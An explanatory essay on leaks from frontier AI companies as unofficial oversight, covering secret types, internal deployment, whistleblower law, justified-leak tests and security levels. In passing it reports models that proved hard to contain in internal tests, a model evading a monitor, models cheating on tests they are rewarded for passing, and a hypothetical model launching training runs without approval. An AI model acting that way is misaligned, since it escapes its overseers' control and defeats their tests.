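# Leaks from Frontier AI Companies as an Unofficial Form of Oversight

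## What AI companies keep secret and how it gets out

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They publish a good deal about the models they sell, but much less about how they trained them, what stronger models they already use in-house, what went wrong in testing and how the staff argued about it. Some of this reaches the public because insiders disclose it without permission. These leaks have become an unofficial form of oversight because legislators, journalists and outside researchers learn things from them that the companies had not volunteered. Leaks can also reveal information useful to thieves, rival states or careless developers, so people disagree about whether to welcome them.

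### How information leaves a company

In everyday use, "leak" covers almost any escape of secret information. It helps to separate five events that the word lumps together.

- A *leak* is the disclosure of non-public information to an outsider by a person who has access to it but lacks the owner's permission. In November 2026, for example, AI company employees told the news site Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.
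- A *plant* looks the same in print, but the organization's leaders have approved it. An executive might have an aide pass a flattering test score to a reporter on condition that the story credits "a person familiar with the matter".
- *Accidental exposure* happens when someone leaves non-public material within outsiders' reach by mistake. In July 2025 a US government staff member accidentally gave away access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, as Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, recount.
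- *Theft* is the taking of non-public information for the use of a rival, a state or a criminal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.
- *Whistleblowing* is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to anyone able to act on it. Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed that the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, a case that the legal scholar Sonia Katyal describes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

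Whistleblowing and leaking overlap. Wylie did both, and risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements. But an engineer can blow the whistle without leaking by taking a concern to the company's own board, and some leaks aren't whistleblowing, such as when an employee gives a launch date to a gadget site.

### Four kinds of secret

How much good or harm a disclosure does depends largely on what it contains.

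| Kind of secret | Who inside holds it | What an overseer could do with it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model | The staff who store and run the model, a group the company can keep small | Test the model directly, including versions without the public safeguards | Run the model at once, retrain it and strip out its safeguards |
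| Method secrets: unpublished techniques for building or training models | Researchers, engineers and executives, in code, documents, messages and memory | Judge whether a training practice makes models harder to control | Build better models for years, given enough chips, data and engineers, or sell the technique |
| Capability information: what a model can do, including unreleased models and test results | Evaluation teams, researchers, managers and staff who use the model at work | Spot sudden jumps in dangerous skills and prepare defences | Learn a rival's plans and timing, and pick out the model most worth stealing |
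| Conduct information: contracts, safety decisions, incidents, broken promises | Safety, security, legal and policy staff, executives and the board | Compare the company's behaviour with its promises and with the law | Usually little, beyond embarrassing the company or studying its safeguards to evade them |

Weights are the easiest of these to secure because they are stored as files on servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

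Methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that a single training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads. Some techniques take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences, and the experts RAND consulted thought that even a transformative one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Methods are also very valuable, since between 2012 and 2023 better ones halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

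Stolen weights work immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but they can use it in every later model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had obtained that technique before its publication could have made all their later models more useful.

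Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that capability test scores and the share of computing power a company devotes to its internal models would help outsiders judge how fast AI is taking over AI research. The same figures could also alert competitors to a new training run well before release, or lead them to speed up their own work.

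Disclosing information about a company's conduct generally helps overseers more than it helps competitors or attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what an outside auditor would want besides access to the models: incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. Little of that would help anyone build a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the disclosure of internal governance documents mainly as a risk to reputation. Detailed accounts of safeguards are an exception because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, they could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get around those safeguards.

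No single employee knows all of this. The essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that staff may hear about some capabilities early, but that there is much they do not know and much that is public anyway. A leaker may therefore have an accurate but very incomplete understanding of the company.

The four kinds of information also appear together in the same documents. Suppose an internal incident report describes how an unreleased model evaded a monitor. The description of the failure and management's response is conduct information, and how often the failure happened is capability information. The change in training that caused it is a method secret, and a link to the stored model would point a thief toward the weights. Sometimes a source or a reporter can remove the method and still convey the warning. Mills described models that were hard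 to control and disputes over whether to release them, but said about training only that models rewarded for passing tests learn to cheat on them, which researchers had long known. Removing the method is much harder when the danger lies in a new training technique itself.

### Internal deployment

Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale. They cannot do so during internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work before or without releasing it publicly. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to do more of this for commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build the next model sooner, and selling access would give competitors the same help.

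The gap between AI companies' internal and public models was visible by August 2025, when Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not release it for months. By November 2026, according to Mills's sources, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

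Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often let staff use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems do things that no customer's chatbot can, such as change the company's code or launch training runs. Internal models also generate none of the user complaints, outside research, press coverage and analysis by rivals that follow when a company sells a model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols regulators see before testing begins.

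Some newer laws also cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires companies to send the state confidential summaries of the risks, but Kwon and Casper find that it provides no independent way to verify them. They call the problem circular because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." An employee can supply that information by leaking it, so a leak about an internal model is more useful to an overseer than a leak about a product anyone can test.

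### Why most insiders stay silent

Employees of AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements, which make disclosure a breach of contract. Some also accept non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism even if it reveals nothing secret. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how Meta enforced an arbitration clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, after she published a critical book about the company. The clause barred her from promoting the book, and at a public event in London she mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

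Employees also have financial reasons to abide by these contracts. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which employees may have to hold for years before they can sell. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a cause, and Transformer notes that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even equity that people had already earned at risk. The law firm Fenwick, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advises AI companies to watch valued employees more closely when they sell equity, interview elsewhere or show signs of resigning, and to demand sworn certifications when they leave. This advice would also cover valued employees preparing to quit over a safety concern.

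The fear of dismissal has a recent basis. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The three dispute the company's account, according to the Associated Press. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the episode showed that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That overstates the labs' control a little, because more than two dozen people were talking to Axios seven weeks later.

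Trade secret law reinforces the contracts. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Information that an employee has only memorized may also qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. Because protection depends on reasonable measures, companies have a legal motive to restrict access to a wide range of material.

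The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section sets a prison term of up to 15 years for anyone who takes a trade secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The section on ordinary trade secret theft sets a term of up to 10 years for anyone who intends the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and who intends or knows that the owner will be harmed. An employee who tells a reporter about a safety failure, without intending anyone to profit, does not obviously fit either description.

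In civil lawsuits, however, the uncertainty works in the company's favour. A broken safety promise may have no economic value as a secret, and so may not be a trade secret. But Katyal observes that most companies assert trade secrecy even over material that may not qualify, and that nobody can check the claim without seeing the material. Few employees will want to pay to contest the claim in court.

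### What trade secret law already permits

In 2016, Congress gave people immunity under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, provided their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation may share the secret with their lawyer and use it in the case under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same rights.

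Employers must mention the immunity in any new contract that governs confidential information. A company that omits the notice can still sue the employee, but cannot recover punitive damages or its legal fees. Katyal sees merit in the arrangement because officials and lawyers, who have their own duties of confidentiality, can examine a secret without revealing it to competitors or the public.

The exception does not cover disclosures to reporters or independent safety researchers. It also requires a suspected breach of law, and a company can take alarming risks with a powerful model without breaking the law. Immunity from a trade secret claim does not by itself stop a company from firing the whistleblower. Where protection against retaliation exists, it comes from separate state, federal and European whistleblower laws.

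### From insider to print

Insiders usually go to a reporter only after other routes have failed. A Transformer writer who covered Edward Snowden's disclosures for the Guardian recalls that almost all of these whistleblowers had first raised concerns informally, generally more than once, and then tried an official channel without success.

A source and a reporter first agree on terms. A source who speaks on the record can be named, while one who speaks on background lets the reporter use the information but not the name. In a careful newsroom the reporter knows who the source is, and often an editor does too. The reporter then tries to confirm that the person holds the job they claim and could have known the information, asks for documents or messages, and looks for other people who can confirm the account. Those people need to have learned of it independently, because two people who heard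 a story from the same colleague count as one source.

Before publication, the reporter asks the company to comment on the claims. This catches errors and lets the company give its side. It also gives the company time to prepare a response, argue that publishing some detail would endanger security, or start looking for the person who talked.

Mills's article draws on more than two dozen sources inside and outside the companies, and it quotes an unnamed researcher who expects that models smarter than people will be able to trick them. It also includes replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back even if doing so hurts it. Neither spokesperson disputed that stronger models exist, which mildly supports the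 claim that they do.

Readers can check parts of the article, such as public posts in which company leaders worry about the pace of development, but not its central claim that the newest models proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Mills describes the sources for that claim only as "familiar with the internal debates", which could mean the engineer who ran the tests or a colleague who only heard about them. Readers also cannot tell whether a source owns shares, holds a grudge or spoke with management's approval. With two dozen sources, the claim is unlikely to be invented, but the sources could share a misunderstanding, and a legislator who reads the article has no way to question any of them.

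## The case for leaks as a necessary check

Some people hold that the public could not keep frontier AI companies in check without leaks, even if not every leak does good. Their argument has four premises.

1. Only a company's own staff know about some of the serious risks its models pose.
2. The company gains from keeping quiet about them, because disclosure could delay a launch, drive customers away or bring on regulation.
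3. Legislators, regulators and reporters cannot ask about something they do not know exists.
4. No authorized channel reliably brings these risks to an overseer when the company would rather hide them.
5. So the public will learn about some serious risks only if an insider discloses them without permission.

Premise 4 is necessary because, if a working channel existed, insiders could use it instead of leaking, and the conclusion would fail even if the first three premises were true. The immunity in US trade secret law is too narrow to provide that channel, because it covers only disclosures about suspected violations of law.

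The political scientist Rahul Sagar reached a similar conclusion about governments in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He argues that lawmakers and judges often defer to officials who claim to need secrecy, because they lack the information to challenge the claim, so abuses come to light more often through leaks to the press. The CIA's review of the book, also titled *Secrets and Leaks*, adds that, in Sagar's argument, Congress cannot police intelligence work in advance because it depends on the executive branch for information, but it investigates well once a leak has revealed something.

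In another review, *Secrets and Leaks*, Aftergood (2014) finds Sagar too pessimistic about official remedies. Between 1996 and 2012, a government appeals panel overturned agencies' secrecy decisions completely in 27% of cases and partly in another 41%. This is good evidence that officials will sometimes overrule other officials' secrecy. But such a panel can review only documents that somebody knows about, so this evidence does little to weaken premise 3. AI companies also face no comparable panel.

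### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies applied this argument to their own industry in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies knew much that outsiders did not about what their systems could do, how adequate their safeguards were and how likely various harms were. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

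Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were at OpenAI at the time. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories wanted companies to commit to four principles:

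- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of them over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with equity that staff had already earned.
- They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
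- They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle concerns leaks, and it is conditional. Hilton and colleagues want staff to remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and they accept that staff should then raise concerns through that process "initially." That word implies that staff could still go public if the process failed them, so a company could not end the right to warn just by setting up an ineffective hotline.

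The letter does not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The right is worth very little if the company decides, and very broad if each employee does. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to that breadth in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam argued that safety staff could disclose whatever they liked on their own judgment, and that leaks of confidential information from AI labs could be "outright dangerous." He also feared for an informal bargain under which lab leaders let staff worry about AI in public as long as they kept the company's secrets.

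The bargain has some value, but outsiders can check little if staff may say that they are worried but not what they have seen. Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought the fourth principle was a lot to ask of companies, and suggested that in an extreme case an insider should break the rules and accept the consequences, which others could then choose to soften.

A case in the same post bears on premise 4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he sent the board a memo about the company's weak security, the company reprimanded him for it, and it later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI's official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner's account is only one side, but if it is accurate, an employee could lose their job even for reporting a concern to the company's own board.

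### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

Premise 3 draws on the study of government secrecy. *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), distinguishes secrets that outsiders know are being kept from secrets they do not suspect. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance, but not what was said, the discussion is a *shallow secret*, and she can ask about it. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a *deep secret*, and she does not know to ask. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes that it is hard to request a record under the US Freedom of Information Act without knowing that it exists.

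Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

An AI company might train a model that can break into computer systems far better than any on sale, and use it for its own work without announcing it. The secret is deepest if only the training team and a few executives know. Telling fifty more engineers makes it shallower, but telling one government evaluator may do more, because the evaluator has a different job and different loyalties. Pozen makes this point with a hypothetical CIA assassination plot, which a handful of Justice Department lawyers might stop because their main duty is to enforce the law. Timing also matters, because an evaluator who hears about the model before the company connects it to its own systems can object, but six months later can only investigate.

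The deep secret is this model's unexpected ability to break into most hospitals' networks. Everyone knows that AI companies are always training new and better models, but the public has no reason to suspect one that can do this. Calling the secret "a better model" makes it look shallow, as almost any secret does if one describes it generally enough. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to develop new weapons, but hardly any of them could have expected a nuclear one.

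A leak may do much of its good by letting outsiders know that a secret exists. After the Axios report of November 2026, a senator could ask OpenAI and Anthropic what their unreleased models had done in containment tests. A source who reveals only that something exists, and roughly what it is, gives overseers enough to ask about it while giving a thief much less to use.

Pozen's argument does not fully apply to companies, because citizens can demand an account from a government on the grounds that it acts in their name, which a company does not do. However, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who introduced the distinction, developed it for private dealings such as contracts, where a deep secret leaves the other party unable to protect herself. People whom a dangerous model might harm are in the same position, even if they have never bought anything from the company. But a secret's depth alone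 doesn't show that anyone ought to disclose it. Some deep secrets are harmless, probably including an unannounced model with no alarming abilities.

### Three tests for a justified leak

Even if some leaks are necessary, an insider needs a way to tell which ones. Sagar, Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, and the European Court of Human Rights have each proposed a test, though none had AI companies in mind.

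Sagar thinks an official may be morally justified in leaking a state secret if five conditions, which Aftergood quotes, are met. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and be as limited as possible. The official must also leak openly, although Sagar permits anonymity when the leak reveals gross wrongdoing. According to the New Statesman (2013), Sagar's ideal whistleblower would contact their boss before going to the press.

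These conditions leave a lot to judgment. Aftergood thought that Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance met most or all of them, whereas Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, thought that the disclosures did badly against them. Shafer blamed the conditions, complaining that the one about public safety is so vague that it "vaporizes on the page as you read it."

Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, proposed a defence that people could use in court when prosecutors charge them over a national security leak. The defendant would have to show three things:

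- They reasonably believed that the leak would expose a substantial violation of law, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance.
- They took reasonable steps to reduce the harm, such as removing sensitive details or choosing a newspaper with experience of handling secrets.
- They used a channel likely to bring the information to the public.

The burden of proof would then shift to prosecutors, who would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and that it outweighed the expected benefit. Benkler puts the burden on the government because it is more likely to have the facts about harm, and because officials have often exaggerated it. He would also exclude harm that comes from exposing the wrongdoing itself, since otherwise the defence would weaken as the conduct became more shocking. The defence remains a proposal,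 and *The Public Interest Defense*, an article on reforming the Espionage Act, calls genuine reform a long shot.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of a man who had leaked documents from a private company. Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg. In late 2012 he gave a journalist fourteen corporate tax returns and two covering letters, which showed how multinational companies arranged their taxes. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. The European judges found by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated his freedom of expression (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg*).

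The European Court of Human Rights applied six criteria from an earlier case: whether other channels were available, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the harm done, the source's good faith and the severity of the punishment. It also refined these criteria in ways that matter for AI. Information about lawful conduct can qualify, though it generally counts for less than information about crimes. When the conduct is both lawful and part of the employer's normal business, a source may go straight to the media, because the employer has no wrongdoing to correct. The court also rejected the Luxembourg courts' demand for "essential, new and previously unknown" information, because people may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts.

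| | Sagar | Benkler | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Officials who leak state secrets | People whom prosecutors charge over national security leaks | Employees, public or private, who face punishment for disclosing workplace secrets |
| What the leak must reveal | An abuse of public authority | A substantial violation of law, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance | A matter of public interest: illegal acts count most, then reprehensible ones, then controversial ones |
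| Evidence | Clear and convincing | Enough for a reasonable belief | The source must check it as far as possible, but may turn out to be wrong |
| Harm | No disproportionate threat to public safety, and as narrow a leak as possible | The source must reduce it; prosecutors must prove that what remains outweighs the benefit | Judges weigh all of it, including harm to customers and the public |
| Route | The boss first, then the press | Any channel likely to reach the public, with some preference for careful ones | Internal first, unless that would be ineffective, risk retaliation or make no sense because the conduct is lawful and normal |
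| Motive and identity | The source gives their name, except over gross wrongdoing | Motive is not an element | The source must act in good faith, without seeking gain or pursuing a grudge |
| What passing provides | Moral justification | A criminal defence or a lighter sentence | Protection from disproportionate punishment, in countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights |

### An invented leak

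Suppose an AI company has promised the public that its internal models never start training runs without human approval. An engineer reads an incident report showing that an unreleased model did so eleven times in a month, and that managers kept using it and told nobody outside the company. No law forbids this. The engineer raises it with a manager, who says the matter is closed. Three months after the company passed her over for promotion, she removes two pages about the training method that probably caused the behaviour and gives the rest of the report anonymously to an experienced newspaper.

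The leaker would struggle to meet Sagar's conditions. Her evidence is good and her leak is narrow, but the conditions require an abuse of public authority, which a private company does not have. Even if that condition covered any power over public safety, she would have to give her name unless she could show that breaking a safety promise and concealing it is gross wrongdoing, even though nobody has been hurt.

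The engineer would do much better under Benkler's defence if it were extended to companies. She can reasonably believe that eleven unapproved training runs show a systemic failure, she cut the most dangerous pages, and a newspaper will reach the public. Neither the company's embarrassment over its broken promise nor the lost promotion would count against her. But the defence covers only criminal charges, and she is more likely to face dismissal and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

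European judges would probably protect her too, after looking more closely at her motives. The lost promotion might suggest a grudge, but she took her concern to her manager first and the report contains no personal attack. Because the company broke no law, the public interest in the report would probably carry less weight than if she had exposed a crime. It would still be considerable, since the company misled people about a safety measure. The judges would weigh it against all the harm, including any help the report gives to anyone trying to get around the company's safeguards.

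If she had left in the two pages on the training method, all three tests would be harder to pass. The leak would no longer be as limited as possible, she would have done less to reduce the harm, and judges would have a larger harm to weigh. The tests differ on anonymity and motive, but under all three an insider is more likely to pass by disclosing the conduct and leaving out the method.

### "Nobody elected the leaker"

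The main objection to relying on leaks as a check is that leakers have no mandate. Voters did not choose them, they may not see the whole picture, and if they are anonymous, the public cannot ask about their motives. An employee might leak to hurt a rival team or win an argument about strategy. Some apparent leaks are plants, which Shafer says US officials give reporters almost daily. According to Aftergood, Sagar calls his own conclusion "bitter medicine" because the public can never be sure which disclosures to trust and may end up watching a battle of leaks and counterleaks.

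When a source reveals that a company broke a safety promise, legislators, regulators, directors and customers decide what to do about it. The leak itself does not change any law, stop any training run or remove any executive. If the secret had held, the company's executives, who like the leaker were not elected, would have made the decision alone.

A leaker's motive matters less than it seems, because a genuine incident report is just as genuine when a resentful employee leaks it. This is why Benkler's defence concentrates on the conduct a leak exposes. A source with a grudge can still mislead people by choosing what to leave out, and newspaper readers may never notice. But an overseer who knows that one report exists can demand the others.

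Benkler adds that a leaker's independence is useful in itself. People who work closely together, including supervisors, can come to share the same mistakes, so their internal checks may seem to work when they are failing. He compares a leak to a fuse blowing. It happens when someone who knows what is going on, but has no authority to stop it, can no longer tolerate it. Managers cannot predict who that will be, so they have a reason to behave as if anything bad enough might leak. Benkler admits that leakers and reporters also make mistakes, so he would keep the criminal penalties and add only a defence.

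The reply is convincing for most information about a company's conduct, and for the mere fact that a dangerous model exists. It is much weaker for secret methods and model weights. Once a rival or criminal has copied a training technique, no legislature can undo that, so the leaker really has made the decision for everyone.

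## The case for stopping leaks

People who want AI companies to stop leaks start with secrets that can't be taken back, such as the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023. Delaney and Acharya explain that unreleased models are especially tempting to thieves. In 2025 the cost of training a leading model was approaching $1 billion, and training requires chips that US export controls aim to keep from rivals, so stealing a finished model could be far more attractive than building one. A thief who waits for the public release also stays months behind. Delaney and Acharya worry most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, because China has the energy infrastructure to exploit it on a huge scale.

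On the security view, this worry also applies to ordinary leaks. A memo about a launch date may be harmless, but the leak shows that confidential material can leave the company without anyone stopping it. A spy could use the same route, so on this view a company that cannot keep a memo secret may also be unable to protect its model weights.

That inference is fairly weak for weights, which are much harder to carry out than a memo. RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. One terabyte could hold about 200 million two-page memos. A company can monitor or block transfers that large, but it cannot stop an employee from remembering a memo. The inference is stronger for method secrets, because some are short enough to leak the way a memo does. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and, according to Delaney and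 Acharya, learned how its researchers design models.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this concern a general name. An *information hazard*, according to Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Several of the types he distinguishes apply to AI secrets:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Model weights and complete training recipes belong here.
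- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Suppose a company finds that one unusual kind of training data makes models far better at breaking into computers. A rival who hears only that sentence knows where to look.
- An *attention hazard* comes from drawing notice to something, even if people already know about it. A news story about one company's unreleased hacking model tells spies which company to target, even if it reveals nothing else about the model.

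Calling something an information hazard does not establish that a company should keep it secret. Bostrom's definition requires only that the information may cause harm, and his list of hazards includes embarrassment and damage to reputation. A memo about a broken safety promise is therefore an information hazard for the company that broke it. To justify secrecy, the company would also have to show that disclosing the memo would harm other people more than withholding it would.

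### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts on security and AI. It sorted attacks by the people, time and money behind them, and listed what a company would need to do to stop each kind.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
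| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or one employee with access | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of employees |
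| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 addresses them partly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go: some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting staff use a model without being able to copy it.

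The leading companies are broadly at SL3, according to an outsider's estimate in the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Security varies between the companies. Google stated in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model was aligned with SL2. By February 2026, Anthropic had adopted some measures close to SL4, including a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments.

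No company is near the top level, SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with AI companies and government partners, sets detailed requirements for the level, some of them far from current practice. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive.

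An incident at Anthropic in spring 2026 supports the view that security is too weak. Contractors at outside data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. The contractors could reach it for about two weeks, though nobody took the weights. However, the weak point was a vendor's access, not an employee who talked to a reporter, and Anthropic learned of the problem through an outside tip.

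### Measures that stop both thieves and leakers

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, did not need to hack anything. According to the US indictment, for about a year from May 2022 Ding copied text from files about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google found the uploads only when it searched Ding's network activity logs, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The logs helped convict Ding but had not prevented the theft.

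Companies can limit what any one employee could take by dividing secrets into *compartments*, each open only to the people who need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an invented company where a researcher who chooses training data asks a colleague how a new training recipe depends on that data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. A thief could then get the whole recipe by fooling any one of those people. With compartments, the researcher could get an answer about the data without seeing the rest of the recipe.

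Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's five levels to method secrets, with stricter compartments at each step. At the second level, managers share sensitive research with fewer people. The third adds codewords, separate confidentiality agreements and software that controls access. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At the fifth, people with the most sensitive secrets work in a single compartment, never work on them from home and may have to live on site.

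Access logs record who opened what, and software can flag behaviour that is unusual for a particular employee. Anthropic wants to go further and reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027. It would keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

After a leak, investigators can use the logs to list everyone who opened the document. They can narrow the list with a *canary trap*, in which the company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret. If 400 employees receive a memo in 20 versions, one distinctive phrase printed in a newspaper could reduce the suspects to 20. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include canary traps at their fourth level, along with a programme that compares employees' building entries, travel, meetings and messages. An employee talking to a reporter may leave much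 the same trail as one talking to a spy.

The last measure is dismissal, which OpenAI used against three safety researchers in 2026. It ends the person's access and warns everyone else. But it probably deters conscientious employees more than spies, who have already accepted the risk of prison.

### The unilateralist's curse

A company can lose a dangerous secret even if all its employees mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2016 paper on what they called the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each take an action alone, and judge its value separately, the action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on the most favourable judgement in the group rather than the typical one.

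Suppose ten researchers know a training method that makes models better at designing pathogens, and publishing it would have a value of −10 on some scale, where negative numbers mean harm. Each researcher estimates this value with some random error. Most of the estimates are close to −10, so most of the researchers keep quiet. But one overestimates the value by 12, arrives at +2, and publishes. The more researchers know the method, the more likely it is that someone will make an error that large, even if the additional researchers are just as careful.

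The risk is easy to calculate if every insider has the same probability of wrongly disclosing the secret, *p*, and they all decide independently. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 63% when 1,000 people know it and 5% when 50 do. A security team therefore has a reason to limit access even if it trusts everyone.

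Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should be reluctant to act on their own judgement alone. They might discuss the decision with the others, defer to a group, or take the others' inaction as a sign that they themselves are mistaken. This is good advice for a researcher tempted to publish a dangerous method. It is less reliable for one who wants to expose misconduct, because colleagues may stay silent to protect their jobs and equity even if they think the public should know.

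### The same calculation for warnings

The formula applies equally to disclosures that the public needs. Suppose each insider who knows of a real danger has a 1% chance of reporting it.

| People who know | Chance of at least one wrongful disclosure, at 0.1% each | Chance of at least one report of a real danger, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 39.5% |
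| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |

Cutting the group from 1,000 people to 50 removes most of the risk of a wrongful disclosure, but it also lowers the chance of a warning from near certainty to about 39.5%. If dangerous secrets and hidden dangers were equally common, and a wrongful disclosure did as much harm as a missed warning, the best group would have about 255 people. The probabilities are invented, so the exact number means little, but the example shows that the smallest group is not always the safest.

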